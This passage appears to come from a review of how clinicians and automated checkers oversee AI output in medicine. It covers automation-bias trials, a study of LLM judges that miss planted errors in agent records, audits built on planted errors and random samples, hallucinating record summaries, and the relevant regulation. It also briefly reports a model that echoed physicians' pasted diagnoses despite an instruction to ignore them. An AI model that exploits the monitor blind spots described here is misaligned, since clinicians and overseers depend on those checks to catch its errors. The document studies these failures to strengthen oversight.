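Their data on wrong advice give this conclusion little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis. The reasoning may instead have helped them accept good advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of the 20 cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (15). A regression that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But in the cases where all three formats were equally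 right or wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning (94%) did about as well as those who saw the list (96%).

The ranked list had the worst effect on errors. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early, but the model's list did not have this benefit.

In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

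### Simulated consultations and real clinics

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians question simulated patients aloud in 260 difficult consultations, instead of reading written cases that give all the facts at once. In a random selection of the consultations, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of the others. The comparison favours the assistant because physicians without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

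The assistant also produced suggestions in the unassisted consultations but did not display them, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 56% of consultations if they could see it and in 39% if they could not. Agreement with a wrong suggestion therefore overstates the model's influence, because physicians sometimes make the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), but the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Spitzer and colleagues did not report this baseline, so some of their radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the model.

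In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) moved from simulation to two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist directly or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot took a history and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who used the chatbot without help.

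To test whether the 111 specialists were copying the chatbot's reports, the researchers checked whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not. It did little better than guessing. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content, but it is weaker than that, because a specialist who copies a correct report will write much the same thing as one who works out the diagnosis independently. The specialists' diagnoses agreed with the reports in 67% of cases, and open disagreement was rare (most of the remaining notes were blank). Copying would be detectable only when a report was wrong, and the trial did not plant any wrong reports. The specialists did examine the patients themselves, however, which gave them a way to notice errors that is not available to someone reading written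 cases.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the trials measured. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and a model gets 90 right. If the doctor copies every answer from the model, their score rises by 20 points, but they catch none of the model's errors. This would look like a success in a trial that reported only average accuracy. To learn whether people correct a model, researchers have to look separately at the cases where it was wrong.

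The trials also differed in how often the advice was wrong: 30% of the main test cases in the mammography experiment, half of the cases in the Pakistani trial, and 20% to 35% of Spitzer and colleagues' cases, depending on the format. Frequent errors do more damage, but they also give doctors more chances to learn that the advice is unreliable. A reviewer who sees one error in a hundred may be less alert, so the trials' results may not hold for a system with a different error rate.

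Another difference is how easy the advice is to check. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps in such tasks because a radiologist can quickly look at a marked region, while checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This fits earlier experiments, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Accountability also seems to affect automation bias, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

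### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people over-rely on a machine less if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The clinical evidence is less clear. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

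This result does not show that seeing the model's answer first is safer. The model alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for physicians before they saw its answer, so relying on it more would raise the average. The trial did not plant errors.

The order also affected the model. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although instructed to disregard these answers, the model produced a supposedly independent list that contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of cases when the model went first. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first, so a team should give the model the records without the clinician's view, much as it should keep a favoured conclusion out of an agent's prompt.

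People who commit to an answer first can also still abandon a correct one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. In 38 of those cases, about 7% of all assessments, they went from a right answer to a wrong one. The rate for misleading advice must be higher, because the total includes many assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

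Having reviewers write down an answer before they see the model's is useful because it shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Reviewers' own impressions of the model's influence are a poor substitute. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate with AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so the ratings did not show whether it had helped.

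### Showing the source for each claim

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them a model's answers with the passages it had cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

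In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. When physicians thought no passage supported the model's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a passage did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The physicians did not reliably notice when a passage concerned the right disease and drug but did not establish the claim.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. The ratings were still informative, since the model was right on 93% of questions where most raters thought the sources supported its answer and on 66% of the others. Showing sources therefore seems to help people use good answers and reject unsupported ones, but also to make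 wrong answers with plausible sources harder to reject.

More trust in a system is not evidence that its users catch more errors. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) evaluated source previews in a urology chatbot, and trust is the goal stated in its title. The links between numbers and code in Ifargan and colleagues' generated papers could also create false confidence.

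### Models as reviewers

If people miss errors, a second model could check the first. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this in November 2026 with six open-weight models. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, in which an agent looked up results or prepared orders in a simulated health record, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. Ghafouri then measured how much more often the models flagged a faulty copy than its correct original. A score of 0 means a model cannot tell them apart, and 1 is perfect.

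When the models saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 on errors that left the answer unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs. With the full run, including the data the record system returned, they scored 0.75. Those data alone added 0.39 to the score. The agent's own reasoning added nothing overall and made the models worse at spotting misreported values.

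The table compares a majority vote of the six models with a simple program that applied fixed rules.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Caught by rules | Caught by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
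| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |

The rules and the models together caught 97% of the errors. Adding more models helped much less because they tended to miss the same errors. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on medicine, did worse than the general version and passed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Ghafouri also read 40 verdicts that declared faulty runs safe. In nine, the model had identified a reported value that contradicted the record but still passed the run.

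The 97% figure is probably optimistic, since Ghafouri designed both the errors and the rules, each faulty run contained only one error, and the tasks were short. A misread unit leaves a visible contradiction in the record, but a dose count that ignores survival time may not.

### Planted errors and random samples

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors as researchers do, by planting known errors in the output they review. Suppose a team plants 20 errors in an agent's output and the reviewer catches 14 of them, or 70%, along with 35 genuine errors. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones, there were about 50 genuine errors and the reviewer missed about 15. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which puts the number of genuine errors between about 40 and 77. The result also depends on which kinds of error the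 team plants. In Ghafouri's study, a test that used only wrong-patient errors would have suggested that the models were perfect. After the test, the team has to remove every planted error from the data.

Many hospitals would prefer people to review only what a model flags, because this takes less time. The strongest model in Ghafouri's study caught 85% of errors. If 1% of actions were faulty, only a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Among 10,000 actions, a person would review about 340 warnings to find 85 errors, and the other 15 errors would remain among the 9,660 actions nobody reviewed. After many false alarms, the reviewer might also start to dismiss correct warnings.

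A random sample of the unflagged actions can reveal common errors that the model missed, but will probably miss rare ones. If the model had missed an error that affected 3% of these actions, a sample of 400 would contain about 12 examples. If there were 15 errors among 9,660 actions, the same sample would probably contain none. Finding none would show only that the 9,660 actions are unlikely to contain more than about 70 errors. It therefore makes sense to review both the flagged actions and a random sample of the rest, as with the case counts in phenotyping.

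The argument for using planted errors and random samples as routine checks is based on this arithmetic. None of the clinical trials described here tested whether either one improves reviewers' performance. Experiments have directly tested having reviewers make their own judgment first and showing them sources, with mixed results.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the task they are supposed to check. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop.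 It also does not show whether the effect lasts.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine cases leaves doctors with only the hardest ones and erodes their expertise. They did not measure this effect, but the concern applies to chart review. Someone who reads only the charts that a model labels ambiguous gets little practice with ordinary patients. Reading a random sample of charts without the model's labels would provide some of that practice and show whether the reviewer's accuracy was falling.

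### Reviewing a hypothesis instead of a patient

Almost all of these experiments concern diagnosing individual patients, and few studies have examined how experts review a research hypothesis. The closest evidence is the experiment in which statisticians saw only a summary of each of the agents' opposing analyses and passed most of them. Researchers also need a correct answer to score reviewers against. This is harder to establish for a hypothesis than for a diagnosis, and even chart reviewers disagree about diagnoses.

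The percentages from these trials do not apply directly to reviewing hypotheses. A reviewer of a study may have days instead of minutes, and can ask for the code or a new analysis, which should make errors easier to catch. But a doctor can usually diagnose a patient without the model, while nobody can tell by looking through 6,000 records whether dietitian visits go with higher HbA1c. The reviewer therefore has no independent answer to compare with the model's, and checking the model's answer may mean repeating the study. If people defer more when checking is difficult, reviewers of hypotheses are likely to defer more than the doctors in these trials did.

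Two findings probably do carry over. Expertise and training don't reliably protect people from wrong advice, and people risk overlooking what a system fails to flag. Reviewers should therefore have the underlying records and the log of abandoned analyses, as well as the agent's explanation. They can also commit to a judgement before seeing the results, though in a different form. For a study of dietitian visits, a clinician could write down why doctors make referrals, what the analysis must adjust for and which findings would be hard to believe. Researchers could test whether this helps by planting a confounded comparison or an immortal-time error in some study reports and comparing how many reviewers catch it with and without such notes.

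## Observation: published health associations and hospital systems in use

Journal editors and referees already review hypotheses on a large scale, because they check each new health association before publication. Published studies that use NHANES data are a good place to see what passes this review. NHANES is the American health survey from which Fa and Culjak's two agents drew opposite conclusions about vitamin D.

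### A surge of papers from one survey

For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases of scientific papers for titles that contained "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and a third settled disagreements. They kept papers that linked a single factor, such as blood cadmium, to a health condition. This left 341 papers in 147 journals: 25 from 2014 through 2020, 11 from 2021, 33 from 2022, 82 from 2023, and 190 from 2024 up to 9 October.

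The search matches one style of title, so part of the rise could be due to that style becoming more popular. But a simple PubMed search for NHANES also finds more papers overall, with 4,926 from 2023 and 7,876 from 2024.

Many papers used only some years of the survey, without explanation. Of 14 papers on an inflammation index calculated from blood counts, Suchak and colleagues count ten that left out available years (the dates they list suggest eleven). Of the two that related the index to diabetes, one used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used 1999 to 2020. Some of these choices may be innocent. The pandemic interrupted the 2019–2020 round, for example, which may be why so many papers stop at 2018. Without a stated reason, however, a reader cannot distinguish an innocent choice from a search for the years with the best P value.

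### Twenty-eight findings on depression

Depression was the most frequently studied condition, with 28 papers, 24 of them from 2023 or 2024. The papers linked it to vitamin C intake, muscle mass, overactive bladder, pesticides and many other factors. Every paper reported a significant result, and none corrected for the tests run in the other papers. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one family of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that remain significant. After the correction, 13 of the 28 were still significant.

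That number depends heavily on the choice of correction. The better-known Benjamini–Hochberg method would have kept all 28 associations, because it compares the largest P value with 0.05 and the largest here was 0.044. Dividing the 5% threshold by 28 would have kept 12. A more serious problem is that a correction needs the total number of tests, and the list contains only significant results. Nobody knows how many factors researchers tested against depression without finding anything. The latest round of NHANES has more than 700 variables. If researchers had tested 560 that had nothing to do with depression, about 28 would have been significant by chance. But chance would rarely produce the 12 results with P values below 0.001, so some of the associations are very probably real.

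The P values may also reflect selection. Thirteen lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and only three between 0.001 and 0.02. P values from chance findings would be spread evenly across that range, and those from real effects would mostly be lower. Researchers who kept adjusting an analysis until its P value dropped below 0.05 would produce this bunching, although 28 papers are too few to be sure.

A factor that passes the correction is not necessarily a cause of depression. NHANES examines each participant only once, so the link with physical activity, which also passed, could arise because depressed people exercise less.

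### How much of this was AI?

Suchak and colleagues inferred the use of AI from the timing of the papers, their formulaic methods and the existence of free software that loads NHANES data straight into an analysis program. They did not test the papers for machine-written text or ask the researchers how they had worked. The timing and formulaic methods fit automated production, but the software works without a language model, and one of the packages dates from 2019. The number of papers had also tripled in 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the surge, though language models may well have sped up the writing in 2023 and 2024.

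The share of papers with a main author based in China also rose, from 2 of 25 up to 2020 to 292 of 316 from 2021 onwards. Suchak and colleagues suggest that career incentives may play a part, or that small networks may be producing manuscripts in bulk. They do not allege that any individual paper came from a paper mill, a covert business that sells low-quality or fabricated manuscripts. Separating the effect of AI from these other changes would require a comparison group of papers known to have been written without AI.

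All 341 papers passed peer review, however they were produced. Suchak and colleagues note that the data and statistics in such a paper may be sound in isolation. A referee who received the cadmium paper had no reason to know about the other 27. Similarly, the statisticians who reviewed Miao and colleagues' agents never saw the 99 abandoned models.

### Other datasets and the response

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, looked for NHANES papers that studied the same exposure and outcome as another paper. They found 411 between 2021 and July 2025. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three exposure-outcome pairs had six papers each. Papers that use the same survey do not independently confirm one another, but an agent that checks its hypotheses against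 the literature, like Bâra and Oprea's, could count each one as independent confirmation.

The problem extends to other open data. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops standards for rating medical evidence, discusses a study of the nine most affected datasets. One of them, MIMIC, consists of hospital records. About half of the papers published from the nine datasets in 2025 were in excess of the number forecast from earlier trends. Some of that growth will be legitimate, and the figure does not show which papers are poor.

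Another is FAERS, which holds 31.8 million reports of suspected side effects that patients, consumers and health professionals have sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. Reporting is voluntary, and the database does not record how many people took a drug without problems, so researchers cannot calculate a risk from the reports. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) describes one journal's decision to stop accepting papers based on FAERS.

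A ban is simple to apply, but it also excludes good work. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that surveys like NHANES have supported many important studies, even though their hundreds of variables also let people test every possible correlation and publish the significant ones. The *Journal of Global Health* instead set out reporting rules in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025). Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, offer practical steps for recognising formulaic submissions, which have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. The GRADE Working Group lists warning signs for people who review evidence, including formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, no preregistration and no correction for multiple tests. These signs will catch careless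 authors, but a language model can easily vary a title, and authors can leave failed tests out of the count.

Suchak and colleagues want data owners to issue account numbers that researchers must quote in every paper, so that others can compare what a team applied to study with what it published. UK Biobank, a large British collection of health and genetic data, already requires applications but is still among the nine affected datasets. Many papers use its published summary results, which need no application. They also mention OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records that publishes a log of the code researchers run. A hospital that lets agents into its records could publish a similar log because it controls access and can count every analysis, which nobody can do for a survey that anyone can download.

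### Assistants that read the record

Hospitals have begun giving clinicians language models that search and summarise patients' records. Epic, a large supplier of record software, says its patient summaries are used more than 16 million times a month, according to a news clip from the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). These tools mainly serve care, but people also use them for research. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) includes clinical research and registries among its categories of use, and gives the example of a request to check whether a patient meets a trial's entry criteria.

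In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights in a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and flagged those it classified as hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

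Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, which is too strong. Physicians had checked the detector on only five summaries, where they agreed with it on 286 of 295 facts. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were hallucinations that the detector missed. A statement with no support in the record can also be true. At a Belgian hospital with a similar assistant, a doctor reported that a summary mentioned palliative care, which the team had been considering but no note mentioned.

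The 5.8% figure also does not directly measure what the tool missed, because hospital notes repeat one another. Omissions may still do more damage in research than in care, because a doctor who reads a summary that omits a heart attack can ask the patient, while an agent that builds features from the same summary would record "no heart attack".

The tool was also inconsistent. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning. Some differences may have been trivial, but others could make a patient a case in one run and a non-case in the next. A research team can catch some of these errors with little effort by running the tool twice and having a person check the differences, but this will not reveal a fact that the tool leaves out both times.

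In the survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the survey as showing deep scepticism, but given how many facts the detector flagged, that is a lot of clinicians who might pass on an error.

Other hospitals report quite different results. Stanford University (2026) describes AI-written discharge summaries in a small pilot as safe, with rare errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that the ten-week pilot ran on a unit with 11 attending physicians, who could use, edit or ignore each draft. Physicians reported the safety outcomes themselves, so the results leave out any error that nobody noticed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%. These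 are percentages of summaries, whereas Bodanki and colleagues' 11.79% is a percentage of facts, so they can't be compared directly. Doctors' own summaries also contain errors, and without a comparison group of those, nobody can tell from these figures whether the tools made the records better or worse.

### Model text that becomes data

A mistake in a summary does little harm to research if someone corrects it before it enters the record. At a Dutch academic hospital, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) followed 379 model-drafted discharge summaries over nine weeks. Clinicians copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could trace model text in only 29.1% of the final letters. Many clinicians probably rewrote what they copied, as reviewers should. But a rewritten sentence can still contain the model's error, and a researcher who later reads the letter won't be able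 to tell where the sentence came from.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested the next step by adding artificial AI notes to hospital records that predate language models. Some of the notes raised diagnoses that the record did not support. A clinician judged 14 of these to be genuine overcalls, and seven of them reappeared when another model summarised the record. Five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. With only 14 examples, the true share of overcalls that reappear in summaries could be from about a quarter to three-quarters.

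The later summaries did describe these diagnoses as only possible, but a program that converts a summary into a yes-or-no feature could easily lose that distinction. The repetition can also mislead chart reviewers, who may take the same diagnosis in two documents for the opinions of two clinicians. Hospitals could reduce this risk by labelling model-generated text when it enters the record, because researchers often cannot identify it afterwards.

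### When users stop giving feedback

Users may report little, as the Belgian hospital's experience shows. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant that lists its sources and lets clinicians rate every reply. In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it and rated less than 1% of replies. They gave 190 ratings in total, so at least 838 of them rated nothing.

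The hospital's team suspects that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew that others were watching. It is less likely that the assistant later made fewer mistakes worth reporting, because complaints should then have fallen more than praise. Instead, negative ratings rose from 47% of the total in the pilot to 53% afterwards.

The ratings don't show what share of replies contained errors, because users may not have reported every error. They gave 100 negative ratings for about 20,000 replies. Even if every negative rating concerned an error, users would have reported about half of the errors at an error rate of 1%, and a tenth at 5%. Positive ratings didn't guarantee accuracy either. One physician in the pilot gave a thumbs-up to a reply and commented that it had failed to transcribe an eye operation correctly.

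Individual comments were more useful than the totals. One physician asked why the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology results, and the team traced a similar complaint to pathology results that the system had not indexed correctly. An indexing error like this could affect every cancer patient in a study. Another physician agreed with the assistant's advice on blood thinners but found several mistakes in the bleeding-risk score supporting it. The mistakes did not change the advice for that patient, but they would matter a lot to a researcher collecting scores from thousands of records.

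The hospital's team recommends checking a random sample of conversations and using other models to look for unsafe replies. The sample should include plenty of conversations in which clinicians asked the assistant to write notes, since that text may enter the record and affect the quality of future research data. There were 73 such conversations in the pilot, none of which received feedback, and 3,086 after it.

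## Rules and professional positions: what people are required to decide

Clinicians at the Belgian hospital could choose whether to rate the assistant's replies. Laws and regulators' guidance make other checks compulsory, or at least expected. For example, an agent might report that a subgroup of diabetic patients do worse the more often they see a dietitian. An ethics board, a journal, a drug company and a software developer may all handle this finding before a doctor acts on it, and the rules differ for each of them.

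### Ethics boards

In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, requires ethics boards to weigh a study's risks to participants against its benefits and to check consent and privacy. Many studies of existing records never go before a full board. If researchers receive the 6,000 records without names or other identifiers, the regulation generally does not count the work as research on human subjects. It also exempts many studies of identifiable records.

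A board that does review the study has little reason to ask whether the subgroup is real. Under the regulation, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, which makes it harder to block research because of where its conclusions might lead. But the most serious danger of a hypothesis loop is a long-range effect, because a false finding could harm other patients years later.

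### Evidence for drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects much more once a company uses a phenotype to support a drug. Its *Real-World Data* (2024) covers studies based on health records and insurance claims. According to a summary by the consultancy Carnall Farrar (2024), companies should validate exposures, outcomes and other variables, usually against a reference standard, and consider how misclassified patients could affect the result.

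FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) lists recognizing disease subtypes among the uses of AI and sets out a seven-step procedure for evidence that AI produces. A company states its question, defines the model's exact role and rates the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, reports any departures from it and decides whether the model is adequate.

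The risk rating depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and on the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. In one of FDA's examples, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both the harm and the influence are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full drug vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A mistake could still be serious, but the model has less influence, so FDA rates the risk as medium.

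The staff in the second example measure the vials themselves instead of approving the model's readings. Similarly, having an expert read a random sample of charts without seeing the model's labels would reduce the model's influence and add much more independent evidence than having the expert only approve the labels.

This guidance has been a draft since January 2025. In July 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that FDA's drug centre also planned guidance on checking AI software in clinical investigations. Later that month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Newer documents may be harder to find by searching for "AI", because under a presidential order federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence"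 instead (FDA, 2026).

The draft excludes drug discovery, so a company can use a loop to look for drug targets without following the seven steps. Some uses are harder to classify. In RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, gives the example of AI used in running trials. Such use may never appear in a company's application, but FDA inspectors can still examine it.

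### Software that advises doctors

A developer might instead build the finding into software for doctors. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports the decisions of health professionals, not of patients.
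- It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. For the fourth, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software and which patients' data they used, and that the output identify missing data. It does not recommend disclosing features or hypotheses that the developer tried and dropped. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. The condition requires that the software be designed to allow a review, but it does not require any doctor to carry one out.

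FDA bases this interpretation partly on automation bias, for which it cites a single conference paper from 2004. That is weak evidence, but later experiments on doctors support the concern. They provide less evidence that explaining the software's reasoning will protect anyone.

FDA's examples suggest that an unproven input can bring software under regulation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, it remains a regulated device. A program that used the number of vaccine doses to predict recovery from Long COVID would probably be regulated as a device for the same reason.

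Some critics think FDA regulates too much. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports their complaint that the 2022 version of the guidance added conditions that were arguably not in the law and so held back useful tools. FDA replaced that version in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) says FDA did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

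### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which can include AI in medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

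These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. A hospital that started using its research loop to choose treatments would lose this exemption. If the hospital only published the subgroup, the loop would remain exempt, even if a company built a tool around the subgroup.

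### Reporting guidelines

Journals can ask researchers for details that the law does not require. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) discusses guidance that includes TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for studies of language models in health care. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical tests of decision-support systems, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) used DECIDE-AI to help grade the evidence for 29 medical agents. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and the other nine had only early tests. None reached the next grade, which requires a study of the agent's effect on real clinical work.

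These guidelines mainly help readers judge how well a system performed. A team could describe its model, prompts and accuracy in full and still leave out nine hypotheses that failed.

### How a finding can avoid review

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a loop used only for research |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | In force | Often exempt, and boards disregard later uses of the findings |
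| FDA on health records in drug decisions | Final, non-binding | None until the results support a drug decision |
| FDA on AI evidence for drugs | Draft | None until then, and drug discovery is excluded |
| FDA on decision-support software | Final, non-binding | None until software gives advice about care |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Duties for high-risk systems start in 2027 and 2028 | Exempt if solely for research |
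| Reporting guidelines | Published | Depends on the journal |

These rules cover research participants, drugs and software. A published claim is none of these, and it can move from one setting to another. The dietitian subgroup could appear in a journal, then a treatment guideline, then software that follows the guideline. FDA counts peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines among the "well-understood and accepted sources" that unregulated software can draw on. One of its examples is a program that reminds doctors to order HbA1c tests in line with guidelines.

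FDA says the information should reflect widely accepted knowledge, so one paper should not be enough. But hundreds of formulaic NHANES papers passed peer review, and an association that appears in several of them could look widely accepted.

That leaves much of the checking to guideline writers, who may soon have AI agents to help them. Xu and colleagues list two agents that draft or update guidelines, and neither has a peer-reviewed evaluation. AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes a council report that calls real-time guideline updates promising but warns of opaque reasoning and a lack of rules requiring transparency. If one agent proposes a subgroup and another collects the resulting paper for a guideline, the guideline panel may be the last people to question the evidence before a tool presents it as settled.

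Common ways of rating risk can also make a research loop look harmless. Ye, Dineen and colleagues rank medical models by what they are allowed to do, from explaining medical terms to preparing orders for a clinician's approval. A loop that reads records and writes a report would rank low because it does not act on patients. Yet if a guideline adopted a mistaken subgroup from that report, the error could affect thousands of patients, whereas a mistaken treatment order usually harms one.

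### How much to leave to the machine

Some developers, including Wang and colleagues, who built the Grace Cycle, hope to reduce human involvement in revising hypotheses. The best argument for this is that people are slow and bring their own expectations. Speed can be valuable. Xu and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system, Pharma.AI, that found a new target for a lung disease and reached human trials within 30 months, about a third of the usual time.

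That drug still has to pass its trials, but a subgroup found in patient records may never be tested in one. Automation does not remove expectations, since Miao and colleagues' agents disagreed according to the beliefs written in their prompts. Replacing the people in the Grace Cycle would not have fixed its stopping rule.

Others want experts to approve any claim about causes or mechanisms, because someone has to supply the causal knowledge that the records lack. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a related position on clinical care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says AI "cannot replace physician judgment". AMA delegates adopted policies to that effect in June 2026, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists some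 of the policies' conditions, including that doctors direct the tools' use and that data on safety and efficacy be open to audit.

The value of an expert's approval depends on how well the expert understands the problem. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) notes in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that clinicians train for years in medicine but not in computation. A diabetes specialist may know why patients see a dietitian and still miss immortal time bias. A causal claim therefore needs approval from both someone who knows the patients and someone who knows study design, and these will often be different people.

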